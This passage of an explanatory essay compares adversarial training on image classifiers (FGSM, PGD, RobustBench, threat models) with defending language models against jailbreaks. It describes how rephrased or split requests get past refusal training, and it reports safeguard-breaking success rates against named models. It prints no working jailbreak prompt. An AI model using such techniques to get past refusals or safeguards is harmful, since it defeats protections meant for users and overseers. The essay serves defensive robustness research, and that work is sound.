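# What Ten Years of Adversarial Training on Image Classifiers Teach About Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaks

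## Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and the argument from one to the other

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a trained machine learning model get it wrong. The usual illustration is a photograph of a cat, changed too slightly for a person to notice, that an image-recognition model labels as guacamole. Since about 2014 researchers have written thousands of papers on making image models withstand such inputs, but most of the proposed defenses failed. Adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the model as it learns and teaches it the right answers on those attacks, is one of the few that partly worked.

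Developers of large language models now face a problem that looks similar. They train their models to decline harmful requests, but people keep finding inputs, known as jailbreaks, that get the harmful help anyway. Some researchers who spent years on adversarial images expect jailbreaks to be at least as hard to prevent.

### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier is a function that takes in a picture and puts out a probability for each of its categories, such as 88% for tabby cat and 3% for lynx. The picture is represented as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel. The model computes the probabilities from this list using its weights, which are often millions of numbers set during training.

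Training uses a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss. For classifiers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the model gives "tabby cat" 88% on a picture of a tabby cat, the loss is about 0.13. If it gives 1%, the loss is about 4.6. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight went up slightly. Training software computes the gradient, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many pictures.

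An attacker can apply the gradient calculation used in training to the image instead of the weights. With the weights fixed, the gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher known for breaking published defenses, said in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model."

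The cheapest version of the attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the rule

change to the image = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image)

so that every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. They tried it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values running from 0 to 1 and ε set to 0.25. A simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. People can still read digits altered this much.

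Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed that such small changes have a large effect because they add up across many inputs. Suppose a model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Take 3,072 inputs (a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels), weights with a typical size of 0.1, and an ε of 8/255, or about 0.03. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the total shifts by about 9.6. If the signs are random, the effects mostly cancel and the total typically shifts by about 0.17. This gap widens as the number of inputs grows. Deep networks are only partly linear, so this explanation is a hypothesis about them, but the one-step attack works on them too.

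### The discovery

Research on adversarial examples began earlier than is commonly thought. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of an email could fool a linear spam filter while leaving the message readable. Spammers did much the same in practice, misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones.

Adversarial examples drew wide attention when researchers discovered that the best image models of the day had the same weakness. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2014) searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified picture that would make a deep network give it a wrong label of their choosing. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the changes were so small that people could not tell the altered picture from the original. The altered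 pictures often transferred, meaning they also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. An attacker can therefore build an adversarial example on their own model and use it against another model without seeing how that model works inside.

As Carlini himself says, hardly anyone cares whether a computer mistakes a cat for guacamole. The result mattered because these models scored very well on ordinary test pictures, and those scores turned out to be a poor guide to how the models would handle pictures someone had tampered with.

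To measure progress, researchers mostly agreed on a limit to how much an attacker may change a picture. Commonly, no pixel may change by more than 8/255 of its range. The pictures within the limit form a norm ball around the original. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an attacker picks the worst picture in each ball.

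### How a language model learns to refuse, and how it fails

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token from a probability distribution. Developers first train it on a vast body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches it to decline harmful requests. In the simplest recipe, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes as background, developers mix ordinary questions and answers with harmful requests paired with polite refusals. As with a classifier, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct output, here each token in the example answer. A mix with about 5% refusals is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts that nobody has reworked to get past the training.

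Developers have other training methods, and the choice changes what the model learns. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three openly available models to compare plain fine-tuning on refusals, fine-tuning on written-out reasoning about why a request is unsafe, and preference optimization, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. No method achieved all three of their goals: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and safety behaviour that engineers can correct with small edits.

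A model can learn to react to the wording of a request rather than its meaning. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the example of a model that should refuse to explain how to shoot someone but should suggest where to shoot a good photo. Models often refuse the harmless request too, which researchers call over-refusal. Kim and Kim traced this to the stock refusal sentences in the training data, and found that training on only the reasons for refusing cut false refusals while safety stayed about the same.

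A jailbreak exploits the opposite mistake, in which the model accepts a harmful request because it does not look harmful. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its detective novels and trains it never to reveal who the murderer is. The chatbot declines when a reader asks for the name, but reveals it when the reader asks for the murderer's signed diary entry from the night before the crime. Both requests seek the same secret in different words. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes this weakness: refusal training concentrates on when to refuse and much less on what an unsafe answer would contain, so it handles openly malicious requests but can fail when the user hides the intent. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a method based on the safety of the answer.

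### Words for attackers and their results

An attacker's options depend on how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of a chatbot can. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) put a range of gray-box cases between the two, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its weights. They recommend white-box tests as a check against the worst case and call black-box attacks the most practical. Anyone who can download a model's weights has white-box access to it.

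Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before, or at least soon after, others do. The attackers may be hired experts, volunteers or programs.

The most common score is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of harmful requests that the attacker eventually gets answered. An attack that works on one try in fifty has a success rate of 2% by attempts, but an attacker who makes a hundred independent tries at each request will get about 87% of the requests answered. When the AI safety group FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill had success rates of 98 to 100% in every domain, from chemical weapons to terrorism, so nearly every request got through by either definition.

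Neither number measures how harmful the answer was. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed grading jailbreaks by severity, as security engineers already do with software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the grade would depend on how much capability the attacker gains, how broadly the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use.

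### The argument from images to language

Carlini's talk, given about ten years after the discovery by Szegedy and his colleagues, presented the image record to alignment researchers as a cautionary tale. He later made the case at length with Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper whose title goes on "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". Put as premises, the argument runs:

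1. A jailbreak, like an adversarial example, is an input that someone chose in order to make a trained network fail.
2. The image problem was the easier one. Each picture had a clear right answer, the attacker could make only a bounded change, and the gradient gave a usable way to search for the worst input.
3. Ten years and more than 9,000 papers left it unsolved.
4. So attackers will also break language defenses that developers build in the same way.

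The first premise, that jailbreaks are adversarial examples, is close to standard usage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse of Google's models, treats jailbreaks as the language-model form of adversarial examples. The NIST glossary's definition, a modified input that causes "misclassification or misbehavior", is broad enough to cover both. However, unlike an adversarial image, which must still resemble the original it was made from, a jailbreak need not resemble any original.

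That difference supports much of the second premise. Rando and his co-authors point out that swapping a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog is not an attack, since the right label changes too. Researchers therefore had a reason to keep the altered picture close to the original, and a norm ball was a convenient way to do so. A harmful answer from a language model is harmful whatever the question was, so there is no obvious natural limit on the attacker. Success is also harder to define than it is for images, because people disagree about whether a vague and partly wrong set of instructions counts as harmful. And text comes in separate tokens, so an attacker cannot shift a word by 8/255 in the direction of the gradient, as they could a pixel.

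Carlini supports the third premise with a count of papers and a plot of the best robust accuracy by year, which rose and then flattened. He acknowledges that the problem as posed may have been too hard, since it gave the attacker full access to the model and control of every pixel.

The conclusion is an inference from the easier case to the harder one, and it depends heavily on the words "in the same way". Carlini told his audience to avoid any problem that contains the adversarial example problem, because they would then have to solve both, but he did not tell them to give up.

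*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) independently gives much the same warning, but it attributes the lack of progress on images largely to research habits, namely chasing benchmark numbers and testing defenses badly. If the image problem was simply too hard, the difficulty carries over to language, but if researchers mostly went about it badly, those working on language models could in principle do better.

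### The opposing case

People who doubt the analogy can set out their case in the same form:

1. Text gives the attacker a smaller space to search than images do.
2. A classifier had to name something for every picture, while a language model may refuse when in doubt.
3. Image researchers mostly tested a frozen model that the attacker held in full. A company can watch a deployed system and change it when an attack appears.
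4. So the image record does not show that language defenses will fail.

The point about search space came up in the questions after Carlini's talk, and he agreed that it might make things a lot easier. By his round figures, a text model's input is perhaps a thousand words, each one of a hundred thousand tokens, while an image is a million continuous numbers. There are then about 10 to the power 5,000 possible texts. Even if each of the million numbers can take only the 17 values within 8/255 of the original, there are more than 10 to the power 1,200,000 possible images. Both are far too many to check one by one. Carlini replied that he could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but he thought nobody knew how to do that for a language model.

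A language model can refuse, which may make it easier to defend than an image classifier. A classifier has to label guacamole correctly and never give that label to a cat, so it cannot simply avoid the label. A language model only has to withhold certain content, whatever the context, and a mistaken refusal only annoys the user. Rando and his co-authors report this view but object that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, none of which gives the model grounds to refuse.

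Companies can protect deployed systems with safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that block suspicious inputs or outputs, and they can close accounts and retrain. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026 under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but FAR.AI broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Rando and his co-authors accept that such safeguards protect users, but they worry that the more complex and secretive a system becomes, the less outsiders can test it.

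The next section tests premise 3, the record on images. The sections on threat models and on finding the worst input test premises 1 and 2, along with the claim about search space. The sections on attackers who know the defense, on new jailbreaks and on proof test the conclusion in 4. The section on deployed systems covers the claims about refusing, watching and changing.

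## How adversarial training works on images, and how far it got

The version of adversarial training that lasted began with a precise statement of the goal. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what a robust classifier should achieve, and treated attacking and training as two parts of one problem:

minimize over θ: the average, over (x, y) from D, of [ the maximum, over δ in S, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

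Here x is a picture, as a list of numbers, and y is its correct label. D is the source of labelled pictures, in practice the training set. θ (theta) is the model's weights and L is the loss. δ (delta) is the change the attacker adds to the picture, and S is the set of changes the attacker may choose from. Most of the research uses CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. For CIFAR-10, S usually contains every change that moves no pixel by more than 8/255, so x + δ can be any picture in the norm ball around x.

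The term in square brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that raises the loss the most, with the weights fixed. The trainer chooses weights that keep this worst loss low on average. Researchers call this a min-max objective. Ordinary training is the special case where S contains only "no change".

The objective covers every attack within S, including ones nobody has thought of. If the worst loss for a picture is below about 0.69, the model gives the correct label more than half the probability however the attacker changes the picture within S. This guarantee does not extend to changes outside S.

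### A small example

A model might multiply three inputs by the weights (1, −2, 3), add the results and answer "cat" if the total is above zero. On the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), the total is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.4, so it correctly answers "cat".

Now an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1. The strongest attack lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, which gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.0). The total falls to 0.4 − 0.6 + 0 = −0.2, and the answer flips. The drop of 0.6 is 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, 1 + 2 + 3. No allowed change lowers the total further, because each input has already moved the full 0.1 in the direction that lowers it. The attacker's problem therefore has an exact solution for a linear model.

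Adversarial training looks for weights that withstand this change. The weights (1, 0, 0) give a total of 0.5 on the same input, and the worst allowed change lowers it only to 0.4. But a model with these weights ignores the second and third inputs, even though they might help it classify other pictures. This is one way to explain why robust models do worse on ordinary pictures.

### Projected gradient descent

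A deep network has no such formula, so the trainer has to search for a bad change. The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the norm ball around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a small fixed step α, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
3. If a pixel has left the ball, put it back on the nearest edge. This is the projection.
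4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and x₀ for the random start:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α × sign(gradient of L with respect to xₜ) )

(The "descent" in the name is on the negative of the loss, which amounts to climbing the loss itself.)

A pixel with brightness 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 is allowed to range from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 105 and the step is 2. If the gradient points up, the pixel goes to 107. If the gradient points up again, the next step takes the pixel to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. By then all the other pixels have moved too, and the gradient for this pixel may have changed sign, in which case the pixel drops to 106. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and his colleagues would have moved the pixel from 100 straight to 108 or 92 and stopped. One step is enough on the linear model above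 because the signs of the gradient never change, but in a deep network they do, and the extra steps let the attack respond.

The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks inside the ball, so such a simple search might not come close to the worst change. Mądry and colleagues checked by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but very similar in height, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a model that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone, though they acknowledged that their search could have missed a few much higher peaks.

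### Why the attacks have to be made fresh

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. For each batch of pictures, the software attacks the current model, updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, and discards those pictures. The next time a picture comes up, the software attacks it again from a new random start. By Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, the gradient at the worst input is the right one for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, but in the experiments the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily.

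Researchers now commonly use ten PGD steps of 2/255 each in adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that each training update then takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. The two obvious ways to reduce that compute both went badly.

One shortcut is to train on the one-step attack. With large ε this fails because the attack produces a narrow set of altered pictures, and the network learns to resist those but not others. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way had no resistance to PGD. With small ε the loss is nearly linear within the ball, so one step finds nearly the same picture as PGD and the shortcut is reasonable.

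*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) has a clear example of the failure. Its tests use AutoAttack, a widely used fixed set of four attacks that includes two improved versions of PGD and one attack that needs no gradients. At ε = 2/255, a network trained on the plain one-step attack kept 74.7% robust accuracy. At 12/255, the same recipe gave 0.0% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy of 80.2% showed no sign of the problem. Adding a random start did not help at that size, although two modified one-step methods kept 30% and 32% robust accuracy.

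Testing on the attack used in training hides the problem too. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against one-step attacks with ε = 0.7, on pixels that run from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image the same grey, so no classifier can get 70% of them right.

The other way to save computation is to compute the attacks once, or take them from a different network, and reuse them. The small example shows why this fails. Suppose the trainer keeps the attacked input (0.4, 0.3, 0.0) and trains the model until it gets that input right, which gives the weights (−1, 4, 1). The original input now totals 0.4 and the stored attack 0.8, so the model looks fixed. But an attacker who looks at the new weights will choose (0.6, 0.1, 0.0), for which the total is −0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = −0.2, as bad as before. Mądry and his co-authors also said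 that training real networks on attacks borrowed from similar networks is no defense when the attacker can run PGD on the trained network itself.

### What the first robust models achieved

Mądry's team trained models on two datasets, one of which was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. During training, the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, and took 40 PGD steps of 0.01. With ordinary training, their network classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly, but only 6.4% of digits altered with the one-step attack. With adversarial training, it classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under their hardest test, 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starts.

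CIFAR-10 was much harder. They used a standard network design widened tenfold, which reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. They trained it against seven PGD steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255, and then attacked it in several ways:

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps (as in training) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
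| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The one-step test overstates the model's robustness by about ten points. The last two rows are black-box transfer attacks. Attacks made on an ordinary network barely lower the robust network's accuracy.

Network size also mattered. When the team used adversarial training on very small networks, the network gave the same answer for every picture, even though ordinary training would have produced an accurate classifier. A boundary that separates whole balls is more complicated than one that separates only the pictures at their centres, and a small network cannot represent it.

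Mądry and his co-authors called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" but wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach". They invited others to attack both models.

### What it means that adversarial training held up

People in the field often say that adversarial training "held up" while other defenses fell. This is true in the narrow sense that its reported robust accuracy has been more stable. Many other defenses reported high robust accuracy and then lost most of it when somebody designed a better attack (see the section on testing against informed attackers). The figures for models trained with multi-step PGD have changed much less. Bartoldson and colleagues report that a 40-step PGD test usually gives a figure only about one point higher than AutoAttack does. But one of the modified one-step methods above scored 51.3% under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255 and only 42.4%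 under AutoAttack.

The claim is that the best known attacks lower the measured robust accuracy only a little when the attacker has the weights, stays inside the perturbation ball used in training, and alters pictures from the same dataset. That accuracy can still be low. The first robust CIFAR-10 model was wrong on more than half of the attacked pictures in its own paper's tests. Nor is the claim a proof of robustness, since a stronger attack could always lower the figure further.

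The importance of the ball is easy to see in data from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, who trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks and then tested it at a range of sizes with an automatically tuned version of PGD:

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| 1/255 | 49.1% | 81.1% |
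| 2/255 | 4.9% | 77.7% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.1% |
| 12/255 | not tested | 28.1% |
| 16/255 | not tested | 12.0% |

The ordinary network was nearly useless once the attacker could change each pixel by 2/255, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell gradually as the allowed change grew. It kept falling past the size used in training, and at twice that size the network was right 12% of the time, about what guessing among ten categories would give.

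These changes are all of the same kind and differ only in size. Robustness to one kind of change may give little protection against another. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures overlaid with geometric masks. The networks coped with new mask shapes but not with new mask colours.

### The record on CIFAR-10

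Since about 2020, researchers have compared robust models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Its CIFAR-10 table for changes of up to 8/255 is the closest thing the field has to a single measure of progress.

The 2017 starting point was 45.8% accuracy under attack, measured with PGD. AutoAttack would probably have given a slightly lower figure. A partial copy of the table on Nicholas Carlini's website lists 59.5% for a 2019 model trained with extra unlabelled images. By 2023 the best results were 70.7% and 71.1%. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7%, with clean accuracy of 93.7%.

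Much of this improvement came from scale. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and robust training benefits from far more, so researchers began making additional ones with image generators. The 2024 model was trained on 300 million different synthetic pictures, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

Amini and colleagues set the next record without further training. They added a small operation to the 2024 model before each of its activation functions, the simple non-linear rules a network applies to its internal values. When an internal value is close to its average over the training pictures, the operation replaces it with that average. They argue that these small variations matter little for recognizing a picture but that an attacker can exploit them. Robust accuracy rose to 75.3%, and clean accuracy barely changed.

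The gain is somewhat suspect because flattening small variations also masks the gradient that the attacker follows, as Amini and his co-authors acknowledge. On a smaller network, they designed an attack that takes the added operation into account, and most of the gain survived. The network scored 51.6% without the operation, and with it 53.9% under ordinary PGD and 53.6% under the adapted attack. They also found a gain under an attack that uses no gradients. On a network with ordinary training, the operation did almost nothing against attacks large enough to matter, so the robustness still depends on adversarial training.

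In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that in July 2026 this was still the most robust of the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models for changes of up to 8/255. The models' average robust accuracy was 53.4%, and the newest was from 2024.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports a higher figure outside the leaderboard. Wang replaced the last layer of the 2024 model with one that compares an image's internal representation with a typical example of each category. Wang reports that this raised accuracy under attack from 74.1% to 76.4% in the same test, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The new layer disrupts the gradients that standard attacks need, so Wang put together a special set of attacks for the test. The gain may well be real, but the figure is not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

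Robust accuracy on the leaderboard rose by about 14 points in the first two years and by about 16 in the following five. This supports the claim that the image problem remains unsolved. Ordinary classifiers make almost no mistakes on CIFAR-10, but an attacker can still make the best robust model fail on one image in four. Schwinn et al. blame much of the lack of progress on research habits, including poor testing. Poor testing is unlikely to be the main reason on CIFAR-10, where models have faced the same strong test for years. Their complaint that researchers chase benchmark numbers is more plausible, because so much effort went into defending one dataset of small images against one type and size of perturbation.

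### Would more scale solve it?

If scale produced much of the gain, perhaps more scale would finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to answer this with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that predict how good a larger run would be. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. Their main formula is

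L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where L is a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked pictures, N is the number of weights and D is now the number of training pictures. The remaining letters are constants that they fitted to the runs (this α has nothing to do with the step size in PGD). As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E stays. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic pictures resemble real ones, so better pictures lower the floor.

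The formulas were useful within the range of the experiments. They implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, the team trained a network with 79 million weights that beat the old one, which had 267 million, by about a point.

Extrapolated beyond that range, the formula levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with a network of unlimited size and an unlimited supply of perfect synthetic images. Reaching human performance, which the team also puts at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. That is nearly a billion times the computation their record model used. The exact exponent is unreliable because the extrapolation is enormous and rests on one family of networks and one dataset, and the estimate assumes that nobody finds a more efficient way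 to train.

AutoAttack made the 2024 model fail on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three people and GPT-4 labeled the altered versions of those pictures. The people got about 64% right on average, some 25 points lower than on the originals. If they had labeled all the other pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%. The original label therefore no longer fits what a person sees in roughly a tenth of the 10,000 attacked pictures. Some had become a blur, and others clearly showed a different animal.

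The team also made a stricter count of invalid pictures, treating a picture as valid if two of the four labellers got it right or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid pictures. Excluding them raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

The study was small, and all three people were members of the research team. Even so, it slightly weakens the case that the image record shows pure failure, since the model could never have earned some of the points it missed. The invalid pictures make up 28% of the model's failures, and removing them still leaves a 17-point gap between the model and people.

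### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy next to robust accuracy, but they rarely mention how well an ordinary model does on the same pictures. Bunzel added that comparison for all 186 models in four of RobustBench's tables. The most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures right, while the best ordinary model gets 99.5%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking.

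That comparison is a little unfair because the best ordinary models often use different network designs. So Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same design, or of the nearest design with a published result. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. "Total change 0.5" means a limit of 0.5 on the overall (Euclidean) size of the change, rather than a limit on the change to each pixel. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories.

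| Dataset and limit | Robust models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the same or a similar design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total change 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

About half of the matches are approximate. Some of the largest CIFAR-10 networks have no published version with ordinary training, so Bunzel compared them with a smaller, related network that scores 95.3%. This probably makes the robust models look better than they should, because they were often larger and also trained on millions of synthetic images.

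Adversarial training now reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures somewhat less than it once did. On CIFAR-10, the average accuracy of new robust models on these pictures rose from 87.1% in 2018 to 91.4% in 2024. The loss is still large when a model must distinguish many similar categories. The most robust CIFAR-100 model correctly classifies 75.1% of unaltered pictures and only 44.8% under attack, while the best ordinary model gets 96.1% of unaltered pictures right.

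Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training has to lower accuracy on ordinary images. Some have argued on theoretical grounds that it does, and others that a better definition of robustness would remove the loss. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues give the second view some support. They suggest that attacks during training also produce pictures that no longer match their labels, in which case adversarial training partly teaches the model wrong answers. The robust CIFAR-10 model that comes closest to the best ordinary one, 4.3 points behind, combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

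## Threat models: which attacks a defense is meant to stop

No defense stops every attack. Someone who can rewrite a classifier's weights can make it give any label they like. So a claim that a defense works has to come with a description of the attackers it works against, which security engineers call a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

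An attacker may accept any wrong answer or need a particular one. For example, a malware author wants a scanner to classify a harmful program as safe, and gains nothing if it flags a safe program as harmful.

Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret, like a key, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by sending inputs. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the output they expected from the one they got.

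Capabilities are the changes the attacker may make, such as changing each pixel's value by up to 8/255. This part of the threat model has caused the most disagreement for both images and text.

A stated threat model also makes a claim of robustness testable. If defenders claim robustness to changes of total size up to 1.5, an attack that needs a change of size 3 does not refute the claim, though it may show that the defense has little practical value. Without a stated limit, a claim tends to be either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

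### Why image researchers chose the norm ball

An attack on an image classifier has to alter the image without changing what it shows. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that defining visual similarity exactly would require a formal account of human perception, so researchers settled for a norm ball instead.

The ball has practical advantages. Every picture inside it gets the original's label, so nobody has to relabel millions of altered pictures. The limit is also easy to enforce, because the projection step of PGD only has to move pixels that exceed it back into range. Two laboratories that both use 8/255 can also compare their results.

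According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the one-step attack in 2014, meant this setup as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. They hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. Goodfellow is also an author of the 2018 paper.

Nearly all pictures inside the ball show the same thing as the original, but so do many pictures outside it. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change the pixels along a sharp black-white edge from 0 to 255, about 32 times the usual limit, and no viewer would notice.

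### Changes outside the ball

Engstrom and colleagues rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. For each picture they tried 775 combinations (31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts) and counted the model as right only if it classified every version correctly. They ran this test on a model with ordinary training, one with adversarial training inside the norm ball, and one trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each picture.

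| Model | Unaltered | One random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, norm-ball training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on rotations and shifts | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, norm-ball training | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| MNIST, trained on rotations and shifts | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |

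Norm-ball training gave almost no protection against shifts and rotations on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it made the model more vulnerable to shifts. When the attacker could only shift the digits, the norm-ball model classified 34.1% correctly, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary model. The two models did about equally well against rotation alone.

The attack needs no gradients or knowledge of the model, only the ability to send it images. Still, the last row for each dataset is encouraging, because training against rotations and shifts worked fairly well once the defender included them in the threat model.

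### Training against several kinds of change

A defender might then try to train against every kind of change at once. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) studies the trade-offs of doing this, starting with a problem simple enough for a proof.

A classifier must predict whether a hidden label is +1 or −1 from one strong clue, which equals the label most of the time, and many weak clues, each a tiny multiple of the label plus random noise. With 10,000 weak clues and a multiple of 0.02, the weak clues add up to about +200 or −200, with typical noise of 100, so their total has the same sign as the label about 98% of the time.

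An attacker who can move every clue by 0.04 hardly changes the strong clue but can shift the weak total by 400, from about +200 to about −200. A classifier that relies on the weak total is then nearly always wrong, so the defender should rely on the strong clue. Another attacker, who can change the clues by 2 in total, can apply the whole change to the strong clue and flip it from +1 to −1. The same change would move the weak total by only 2, so against this attacker the defender should rely on the weak clues. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for this problem no classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, can be below one half, which is the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

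Tramèr and Boneh say that real pictures are far more complicated, and on CIFAR-10 they found a milder conflict. A network trained against pixel changes of up to 4/255 classified 71.0% of pictures correctly against these changes. The same network got 8.7% when the attacker could choose, for each picture, between a pixel change and a rotation with a shift. A network trained only on rotations and shifts got 0% against the pixel changes. Training on whichever attack was worse for each picture gave 65.7% against the attacker who could choose.

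They then let the attacker blend the two, for instance by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed pixel change. Accuracy fell to 56.0%, although the total never exceeded one full allowance. So a defender who trains against two kinds of change separately is not protected against mixtures of them, and each additional kind adds its full computation to the training.

### Attacks nobody had thought of

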